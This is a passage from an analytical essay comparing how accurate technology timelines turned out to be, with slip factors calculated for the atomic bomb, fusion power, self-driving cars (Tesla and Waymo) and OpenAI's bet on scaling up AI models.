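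The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a piece of plutonium compress it quickly from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea, but it had low priority because the gun looked much simpler, and he had struggled to make the compression symmetrical. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, now reorganised the laboratory around implosion. It still seemed unlikely to work, but without it the expensive plutonium factories would contribute nothing to the war.

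In August 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The uranium bomb was ready on time. Groves explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that "scientific difficulties" had ended the hope of an implosion bomb by late spring, and he moved the first test to early July. The test took place on 16 July, a day less than a year after the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun.

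The MAUD Committee's sufficiency claim still holds, because the uranium gun bomb worked without an unplanned discovery. The claim that a gun would work with plutonium from a reactor was false. Implosion is a borderline case, since the idea already existed but nobody had shown that it could produce an explosion. If the project had used only plutonium, its success would have depended on a method that its managers had treated as a sideline a year earlier.

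### The same physicists turn to fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen such as deuterium. Nuclei repel one another, so they have to collide at very high speed to fuse, which in practice means heating the fuel to about 100 million degrees. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. No solid wall can hold it, but magnetic fields can push on it because its particles carry electric charge. An electric current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it inwards, which physicists call the pinch effect.

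Thomson, the former MAUD chairman, applied for a patent on a ring-shaped fusion reactor in 1946. The full version, submitted the next year, described a machine that would take in 1,900 kilowatts and produce 9,000. He later accepted that no one could yet design a machine that would work straight away, but insisted that "the difficulties are not fundamental and can be overcome" (Hendry and Lawson, 1993, *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960*).

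Peierls was much less confident. He showed that Thomson's original arrangement of magnetic fields could not hold the fuel, and Thomson switched to the pinch effect. At a meeting in January 1947, Peierls warned that unknown effects might spoil the excellent confinement that simple theories predicted. He had trusted an untested calculation about uranium, but he did not trust the calculations about plasma. An insider's confidence is more informative when the same person has withheld it in other cases.

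Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the best-known early date for fusion power. In August 1955, he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that "a method will be found" for controlled fusion "within the next two decades" (quoted by Gateway House). TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists there thought him highly optimistic, but he maintained that he was being conservative. At the next conference, a reporter asked how long fusion would take now, and Bhabha answered "twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

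Bhabha predicted when a method for fusion power would be found, but he didn't claim that known methods were sufficient. He said a method "will" be found, which implies that it was not yet known, and he described the technological problems as formidable. He was also barely an insider, because India's fusion work was still theoretical.

If Bhabha meant electric power, the slip factor is already at least 3.6. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has suggested that he was right "in some sense", because by 1975 researchers had confined plasma at around ten million degrees and detected neutrons from it. That reading makes the forecast much easier to meet than it sounded in 1955. Bhabha had also said that fusion would then solve the world's energy problems for ever, which a laboratory experiment could not do.

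### ZETA and the instabilities

In 1957, Britain had the world's largest fusion machine, ZETA. It was a ring-shaped pinch device at Harwell, the atomic research centre that Cockcroft had directed. On 30 August, it began to emit large numbers of neutrons, which fusion in deuterium should produce. The government was careful at first. In November, the minister Reginald Maudling told Parliament that the neutrons probably came from thermonuclear reactions but might have another cause (Hansard, 1957).

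On 24 January 1958, about 400 journalists came to Harwell. Cockcroft read a cautious statement, but under questioning he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018). The newspapers announced unlimited energy. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Austin, also congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction". Harwell withdrew the claim less than four months later.

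Other insiders had been more doubtful all along. TIME's *Toward H-Power* reported that Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team, would not commit himself, and that James Tuck at Los Alamos wanted to learn more. Lyman Spitzer, who founded the American magnetic fusion programme, noticed that the results did not fit the theory and suspected an unknown mechanism.

The mechanism was a plasma instability, a small disturbance that makes itself larger. Two kinds were common in pinch machines. In a sausage instability, the magnetic field at the surface of the plasma column is stronger where the column is slightly thinner, so it squeezes those spots thinner still, and the column begins to look like a string of sausages. In a kink instability, the column bends slightly. The field is stronger on the inside of the bend than on the outside, so it pushes the bend further out until the plasma hits the wall,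 often within millionths of a second.

The Harwell team knew about the kinks and had added a second magnetic field to keep the plasma away from the walls. But sausage instabilities also create strong electric fields, which accelerate some deuterium nuclei into slower ones. These collisions produced the neutrons, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017). *Time-resolved measurement of neutron energy isotropy in a sheared-flow-stabilized Z pinch* (2024) recounts that the fast nuclei in early pinch experiments had energies of up to 200,000 electronvolts. That is hundreds of times the average particle energy in a plasma at ZETA's reported five million degrees.

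Nuclei were therefore fusing, but not because the plasma was hot. The difference is decisive for a power station. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) notes that a machine that gets much of its fusion from such beams may never release more energy than goes into the fuel, however large it is. The neutron count had looked like progress towards a reactor, but it was partly a result of the plasma breaking up.

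Some physicists did foresee that instabilities might be a problem. Herbert Skinner, Harwell's head of general physics, wrote in 1948 that it would be "useless to do much further planning" before physicists had settled whether such disturbances would destroy the confinement. A colleague was already studying them. But Hendry and Lawson found that real plasmas were so complex that theorists could contribute little in the early 1950s, and the experimenters went ahead without them, unable to calculate how serious the problem was.

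In January 1958, Cockcroft also estimated that fusion power would take at least ten years and possibly 50, with "twenty plus" as the most reasonable guess. Almost 69 years have passed, so the slip factor is at least 3.4 for his best guess and about 1.4 for his longest estimate. The tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a far stronger magnetic field along the ring, became the leading method instead of the pinch. Soviet researchers reported much better results from it in 1968, a British team confirmed the measurements, and most of the field switched to it.

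### Dates that depended on money

Fusion researchers often answer that their forecasts depended on funding that governments never provided. The best evidence for this is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It gave five funding paths, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor that would show utilities a working power station.

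| Funding path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level of effort research | Might never be built | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate path cost more in total than the accelerated one because it paid for staff and laboratories for more years. Higher annual spending, rather than a higher total, brought the reactor closer.

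The plan helped determine the programme's funding until the early 1980s, when the energy crisis eased and fusion seemed less urgent, as the Department of Energy (1985) explained. For 1996, Congress gave the programme 40 percent less than the department requested and told it to concentrate on the underlying science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. Spending was by then far below the $571 million, in 1978 dollars, that even the moderate path required for that year.

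The reply is therefore fair to the 1976 plan. Its planners stated the funding condition in advance. They also forecast that with low funding a practical system might never be built, and so far that forecast has not been wrong. It would be unfair to count 1998 as a missed date, because the required funding was not provided.

But the plan also depended on good results in physics. On the aggressive path, the tokamak reactor would arrive in 1998 if the results were fair, in 1995 if they were better and in 2005 if they were worse. So even with full funding, the planners foresaw a possible seven-year delay, and that allowed only for the difficulties they could imagine. Nobody tried full funding, so nobody can tell whether it would have produced a reactor by 2005.

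Fusion projects that did get their money offer a partial test. The plan's next large machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982, a slip factor of about 1.3. It first used deuterium-tritium, the fuel it was designed for, in 1993. ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, has received many billions of euros from members including the European Union, China and the United States. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034. More money would probably have made fusion arrive sooner, but these machines were late even though they were funded.

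The reply doesn't work for Bhabha or Cockcroft either, since they gave their dates without specifying a budget. Harwell's mistake about ZETA came from misreading the physics, not from a lack of money.

A forecast that depends on funding has to be combined with the probability of the funding. Suppose that someone in 1976 saw a 20 percent chance that Congress would pay for the aggressive path for two decades, a 50 percent chance that a reactor would then run by 1998, and almost no chance without the money. The overall probability was

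0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percent

An investor or an energy minister needed that number, but public discussion of fusion was mostly about the date. The General Accounting Office, an outside auditor that reviews federal programmes for Congress, handled this better. It supported further research but described the date of commercial fusion as unknown, and it advised legislators not to rely on fusion for the nation's near-term or mid-term energy needs (GAO, 1979).

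### Ignition and the new dates

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, a gain of about 1.5. The facility uses lasers rather than magnetic confinement. It fires 192 beams into a small cylinder, and the resulting X-rays compress a capsule of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart.

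This was ignition by the laboratory's definition, and it proved that controlled fusion can release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid for the shot, about 100 times what the fusion released. If Bhabha's "method" only had to achieve this kind of gain in a laboratory, his slip factor is 3.4.

The facility's own forecast is a better test of the funding argument, because the government had paid about $3.5 billion to build the facility. When it opened in 2009, its scientists planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, and computer simulations suggested they would. They reached it in December 2022, a slip factor of about 3.9. The capsules had not compressed as evenly as the simulations predicted, and the team needed years of experiments to find out why.

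Private companies now give the most ambitious dates. In 2023, the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and it was still giving that date in February 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, said in 2025 that in 2027 its SPARC tokamak would produce more energy than its plasma absorbs, and that a power station in Virginia would follow in the early 2030s. It is too early to check these predictions, but both companies have missed earlier dates. Helion expected to produce net electricity in 2024, and Commonwealth expected SPARC to reach its energy goal in 2025.

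The fusion companies have tools that the physicists of the 1950s lacked, including stronger superconducting magnets and far better simulations of plasma. They also have a lot of private money, so they will have less reason than their predecessors to blame missed targets on funding.

### Why the outcomes differed

Bomb designers could study the parts of their problem separately. The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test a small bomb, because one below the critical size would not explode. But physicists could use a tiny sample to measure how readily neutrons split uranium-235, engineers could build a 20-stage model of the separation plant, and designers could fire a gun with no uranium-235 in it. A year before the deadline, a measurement showed that the plutonium gun would not work.

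Researchers could not divide up plasma in this way because its particles and magnetic fields constantly affect each other. A larger or hotter machine could also behave in ways that a smaller one had not. Thonemann thought researchers had to "go fairly big" to improve temperature and confinement together. They therefore often spent years building a machine before learning what the next obstacle was.

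The bomb also got far more money in a far shorter time. The Nuclear Museum quotes James Conant, a science administrator behind the American project, warning in September 1941 that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got". The government then spent $2 billion, or about $7 billion in 1978 dollars, most of it in three years. The aggressive fusion path would have cost about twice as much over two decades, but Congress did not fund it.

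The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Gadget* (2026) explains that one reason the bomb was so expensive is that the Americans didn't know which approach would work, so they pursued several at once. Pursuing several turned out to be essential to the schedule. Compton's committee had considered two separation methods, centrifuges and diffusion through porous barriers, "definitely adequate". The project dropped centrifuges during the war, and diffusion was late. A third method, which separates the isotopes with magnets, finished enriching the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

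Fusion researchers tried several routes too. The 1976 plan covered tokamaks, magnetic mirrors and half a dozen other designs. But all of them had to confine a hot plasma that nobody understood well, so one gap in knowledge could hold back the whole field. The problems with the routes to the bomb were more independent of each other. For example, the plutonium-240 that ruled out the plutonium gun design didn't affect the uranium bomb.

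## Self-driving cars

Self-driving car engineers could find problems much faster than fusion researchers, because they could test an unfinished system on public roads every day, with a person ready to take the wheel. Most still missed their target dates. By December 2026, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in more than a dozen cities, but nobody was selling a car that could drive itself everywhere without supervision.

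### Musk's claims

Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, said in September 2014 that the technology for a fully autonomous car would be ready in five or six years, according to *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015). He sounded more certain in March 2015, when he said at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia that he almost viewed autonomous driving as a solved problem. "We know exactly what to do," he said, and Tesla would be there "in a few years".

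The transcript in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Describes the Future of Self-Driving Cars* shows that Musk was not talking about the cars Tesla was selling at the time. He said that motorways and very low speeds were easy, and that the hard part was driving at 10 to 50 miles per hour in towns, where a car might meet playing children or an open manhole. This would take more sensors and computing power. He also expected regulators to wait two or three years after the cars had become safer than human drivers.

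In December 2015, Elon Musk told the journalist Kirsten Korosec that "we have all the pieces" for a car that could handle a whole trip by itself with a lower risk of an accident than a human driver. He said Tesla only had to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments, which he estimated would take "thousands of people for two years". This was a claim of a known path, with a method, a date and a labour estimate. Fifteen months earlier, he had forecast five or six years.

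In October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was making had the hardware to drive itself, including eight cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and a more powerful computer. Musk said that Tesla still had to validate the software and get regulatory approval, but that "the foundation is laid" (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). He promised that by the end of 2017 Tesla would demonstrate a car driving itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then parking itself.

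Tesla did not make the drive in 2017. "I obviously missed the mark with this one," Musk told investors in February 2018, explaining that Model 3 production problems had taken priority. Edelstein (2018), in *Tesla Still Planning Coast-To-Coast Autonomous Drive*, adds that Musk thought Tesla could have made the trip on time with specialised code, but not as a true solution.

In April 2019, Musk told investors he felt "very confident" that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the next year. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him as saying that "next year for sure" there would be more than a million of them on the road. Fortune (2019) reported a weaker version, in which a million cars would have the necessary technology by mid-2020 and Tesla would switch it on later that year. Musk admitted that he was sometimes late but added, "I get it done," according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla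 will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

### What other builders expected

Musk's optimism was not unusual. At the same March 2015 conference, Nvidia's head, Jen-Hsun Huang, said that the "big bang of self-driving cars" was about to happen (Berman, 2015, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang declare self-driving cars*). Huang gave no date, so nobody can check whether his prediction was accurate.

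Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. By the end of 2015, Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, according to Korosec.

The established carmakers gave similar dates. Musk's rivals expected to have autonomous cars by 2019 or 2021, according to a 2016 news story, *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*. General Motors planned a large driverless ride service for 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021, but in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company developing the software.

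### Why the last part was hard

Musk knew what the main obstacle was but still badly underestimated how long it would take to solve. In the December 2015 interview, he dismissed a self-driving car that the programmer George Hotz had built in his garage, because 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases". A corner case is a situation outside the normal range, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car regularly encounters one.

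A car can perform very well in a demonstration and be far too dangerous to sell. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average. The drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles, so the chance of completing it without such a mistake is

e^(−2,800/10,000) ≈ 0.76, or 76 percent

This car would probably have succeeded in Tesla's demonstration. But on the kinds of street where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash only about once every 265,000 miles, judging by the benchmark Waymo uses. If each of the car's mistakes injured someone, it would be about 26 times as dangerous as a human driver.

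Mistakes also take longer to find as they become rarer. If engineers want to see ten mistakes before deciding what to fix, they need about 10,000 miles of driving when the car makes one every 1,000 miles, but ten million miles when it makes one every million. Suppose they get from the first rate to the second in three tenfold improvements, and collect ten mistakes at each of the four rates. They will then do 90 percent of their driving at the lowest rate. Someone who judges by the early improvements will expect to finish much too soon.

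Proving that a car is safe enough is harder still. In the United States, there is roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles of driving. If a self-driving car is exactly as safe as the average human driver, its chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash is

P = e^(−m/100 million)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the car is safer, its builders have to drive far enough that a car no safer than a human would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting P to 0.05 gives

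m = 100 million × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles

A single fatal crash during testing raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. If the car is 20 percent safer than a human driver, it will still have fatal crashes, and its builders have to show that the difference isn't luck. They need about 6.8 billion miles for even a 50 percent chance of showing this. At the 3.9 million driverless miles a week that Waymo averaged in the spring of 2026, 300 million miles would take about a year and a half, and 6.8 billion would take 33 years.

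Early safety records were almost useless for estimating the risk of fatal crashes. Waymo (2023) analyzed its first million miles with no one at the wheel. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have had a 90 percent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Developers also keep changing the software, so any safety record includes some miles driven by older versions.

Engineers can reduce the burden by rehearsing rare situations in simulation. Musk proposed another method, "shadow mode", in which the software computes what it would do while a person drives, and engineers compare its choices with the driver's. This produces a lot of data cheaply, but it can't show how other road users would have reacted to those choices. Builders can also measure injuries instead of deaths, since injuries are much more common.

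### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The service grew slowly at first, but by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, including 50.7 million in the previous three months (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In California alone, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to Hubbard's calculation from state data (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

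Tesla instead sold driver assistance to its customers. Its Full Self-Driving software can steer, brake and follow a route, but the owner has to watch the road and remains responsible. The software had 1.7 million paying users by December 2026, according to a report from Tesla's shareholder meeting (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). In June 2025, Tesla also started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each to monitor the driving.

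Musk announced the first rides without monitors in January 2026. By August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the service's total distance without monitors rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. By late October, the service had driven more than half a million miles in a single week.

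| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| First public rides with no employee in the car | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Cities served | 14 (September 2026) | 8 (December 2026) |
| Cars | About 4,000 (October 2026) | More than 1,300 (December 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week by late October 2026) |

The city counts come from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) and from 刘. The fleet sizes come from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

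In October, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", because Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in a week and Waymo 406,000. Lambert points out that Waymo's number was its weekly average from the spring, and that Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationwide.

Waymo's safety record is now long enough to compare with human drivers, at least for injuries. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of 58. Allowing for chance, a record of three implies an expected number of at most about nine. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, also found fewer crashes. In March 2015, Musk predicted that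 autonomous cars would be "an order of magnitude safer than a person". Waymo's are about 20 times safer measured by serious crashes and nearly six times safer measured by all injury crashes.

Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, since human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped.

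Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have about three injury crashes per million miles, and a serious injury crash only about every six million miles. No reported injuries over more than a million miles is therefore a good sign, but it is too early to compare serious injury crashes.

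People still help Waymo's and Tesla's cars remotely. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely.

### How late the forecasts were

The slip factors depend on what counts as reaching the goal. The table uses two dates: October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and January 2026, when Tesla removed the monitors from its first cars. In the table, "a few years" means three, and forecasts for 2020 have until the end of that year.

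| Forecast | Made in | Time allowed | Slip factor to Waymo's service | Slip factor to Tesla's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: cars for ordinary people | September 2012 | 5 years | 1.6 | Not applicable |
| Musk: technology ready | September 2014 | 5 to 6 years | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Musk: "we'll be there" | March 2015 | 3 years | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Musk: complete autonomy | December 2015 | 2 years | 2.4 | 5.0 |
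| Google: commercial use | By December 2015 | 5 years | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Musk: Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 20 months | Not applicable | 4.0 |

Google's hope for 2020 was accurate, though only for a small service in one area. By that standard, Musk's 2014 forecast was also nearly right, but he made it less accurate by shortening it. Neither Google nor Tesla has built the car Korosec described in December 2015, one that can operate "in any condition and on any road". For that target, the slip factor is already at least 5.5. Tesla's robotaxi fleet is also only about a thousandth of the million Musk forecast.

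Most of the delay did not come from regulators. Musk forecast when the technology would be ready and allowed for regulation separately. Tesla launched its taxis in Texas, which has few restrictions on driverless cars, but still kept employees in the taxis for the first seven months.

### Lidar and maps, or cameras

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Before opening in an area, Waymo makes a detailed three-dimensional map of its streets, including the lanes and traffic lights, so the car can use its sensors mainly to track moving objects. The sensors also compensate for one another's limits, because lidar works in the dark and radar works in fog. The drawbacks are the cost of the equipment and the work of mapping each new area.

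Musk called lidar a "crutch". Tesla's engineers argued that people drive using their eyes, so a car should be able to drive using cameras if its software is good enough. In 2016, Tesla combined cameras with radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it later dropped both from new cars. It relies on neural networks that learn from large amounts of video recorded by customers' cars. This approach makes each car cheaper and should make it easier to enter new cities, but the software has to infer distances that lidar measures directly.

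Waymo's success supports the claim that several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and machine learning are enough for driverless taxis in mapped cities, but not Musk's claim that cars can do without lidar. Tesla's taxis now support a version of Musk's claim, since they drive in parts of several cities using cameras instead of lidar. However, they use newer computers and software than Tesla had when he made it.

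Tesla's claims about its hardware were false. In a question submitted in October 2026, shareholders noted that Tesla had acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, the computer it introduced in 2019, cannot support unsupervised driving. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company did not say when owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. The cars Tesla sold in 2016 had an even older computer. Even the weaker version of the 2019 promise failed, because the million cars lacked the necessary technology.

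### Wrong, or right and early?

Musk may have been wrong in 2015 because the field still needed new machine-learning methods. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and both Waymo and Tesla later used it to interpret data from their cars' sensors. In software that reached most customers in 2024, Tesla also replaced much of the hand-written code for choosing the car's path with a neural network trained on human driving. Tesla's taxis began running without monitors only after these changes. If these changes were necessary, Musk did not have "all the pieces" in December 2015.

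Musk's claim can also be read as right in substance but years early. Waymo opened its service in 2020 with lidar, radar, cameras, maps and neural networks, all of which existed in 2015. Tesla was already using deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, when Musk made his claim. He had also said that the cars would need better sensors and computers, and that the remaining difficulty was the huge number of unusual situations. On this reading, the later networks refined a method that builders already had, and most of the delay came from finding and fixing rare mistakes.

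The disagreement is partly about whether a better kind of neural network counts as a discovery or as engineering. The best evidence for engineering is that Waymo opened its service in 2020, before many of the later improvements. But that service was tiny, and Waymo grew fastest after it had adopted newer networks, raised billions of dollars and bought thousands of cars. The timing therefore can't show whether the networks mattered more than the money and cars.

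Musk's claims held up less well the more precisely he described the path. His March 2015 claim looks mostly right for taxis in mapped cities, though several years too early. His December 2015 claim is more doubtful, because it included driving anywhere and he said Tesla already had the necessary pieces. His 2016 and 2019 claims about particular cars were wrong, because those cars needed a different computer.

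A car that its owner can send anywhere would test the December claim better than a taxi in a limited area. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October 2026 that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. If Tesla meets that date and those cars can drive anywhere, the slip factor for Musk's two-year forecast will be about 5.7.

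## OpenAI, from the bet on scale to "we know how to build AGI"

Tesla took the monitors out of its taxis only after its engineers had begun using neural networks trained on huge amounts of video for more of the driving. Researchers at OpenAI had been betting since about 2017 that a similar approach would work for intelligence in general. They expected larger networks trained on more data to keep gaining abilities, and this forecast was much more accurate than Musk's. In January 2025, Altman went further and said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

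### The bet on scale

In *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's anniversary post, Altman traced the bet on scale to three results from 2017. One program learned to play one-on-one Dota 2, a video game, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) at a scale OpenAI had not tried before. A language model trained only to predict text picked up meaning as well as grammar. A third program used people's judgements of its behaviour to learn what they wanted. Altman wrote that "the innovation was far from done", but that OpenAI knew it had to scale up each result with far more computing power.

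He wrote this eight years later, after the bet had already succeeded. Better evidence is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next.

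The loss fell as a power law in computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), as the programming podcast CoRecursive explains. For computing power, the law was roughly

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million times. These returns diminish steeply, but they were predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them stopping over a range of more than a millionfold.

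The law predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do. OpenAI was betting that useful abilities would appear as the loss fell, without knowing which or when. Later in 2020, it built GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-3 could translate and do simple sums when given a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically for either.

When OpenAI began asking cloud, chip and energy companies for enormous amounts of computing power, almost all of them called the request crazy, Altman recalled in an interview reported by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Microsoft was the first company to agree to it.

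In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the scaling recipe by showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher with about the same computing power. The finding changed how developers should scale their models, but it did not change the expectation that scaling would work.

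### "The Game is Over"

Two months later, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. A columnist argued that it showed how far away AGI still was. Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind research director who had worked on Gato, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that solving the challenges of scaling would deliver AGI.

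This was a known-path claim about AGI, with no date. But de Freitas used "scaling" broadly. His list of remaining work included safety, efficiency, better memory and innovative data, and he said some of these needed research. So his claim can also be read strongly, to mean that larger models of the existing kind are enough, or weakly, to mean that they still need some new ideas.

Gary Marcus, who later wrote with Lenat about Cyc, had made the opposite case that March in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws were observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, as Moore's law might. He added that they measured how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands. Larger models still made things up, and Marcus expected progress to require combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Some insiders, including Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at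 Meta, also thought scale was not enough.

Marcus was right that the law did not guarantee understanding, but wrong to suggest that deep learning was close to a wall. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. His narrower claim from January 2025 is harder to dismiss. He wrote that the field may have reached diminishing returns from "pure LLM scaling", as he had anticipated in 2022 (quoted in VentureBeat).

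OpenAI's own figures partly support the narrower claim. Its models' loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, barely changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The blogger thezvi (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from other kinds of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which predicted text about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Larger models therefore still predicted text better, and OpenAI may have found it gained more by spending the money elsewhere.

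### What developers added after 2022

The first stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. After 2022, developers made three major additions.

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model repeatedly attempts problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. Training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Models trained this way also learned to reason at length before answering, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Agent software lets a model act on its reasoning by opening files, running code, reading error messages and trying again.

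AI progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of its four measures, but could not separate the causes because the changes all came within a few months. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. The new methods may therefore have helped most where developers applied them.

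Whether these additions count as discoveries depends on what researchers already knew in May 2022, when de Freitas made his claim. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning at large scale since 2017 and trained a model to search the web in 2021. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning. All the main ideas existed, but nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason through long problems.

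That makes the new training a borderline case, like implosion in the Manhattan Project. It counts against the strong reading of de Freitas's claim, because the most important gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from larger pretraining runs. It fits the weak reading well, because the models were still large neural networks and developers improved them by using more computing power for a different kind of training.

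### Agents without the missing breakthroughs

In October 2025, many people in the industry thought that useful agents were years away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called existing agents slop and expected another decade of work. Others said that agents first needed a better internal model of the world or continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Two months later, Karpathy compared the newest coding agents to a "powerful alien tool".

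In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin found "literally no progress" on any of the supposed blockers. The best explanation he knew of for what had changed was that developers had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, until models made so few mistakes that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself.

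Arithmetic helps explain why this felt so sudden. If a task has 100 steps and an agent has to get every one right, its chance of success is

P = r^100

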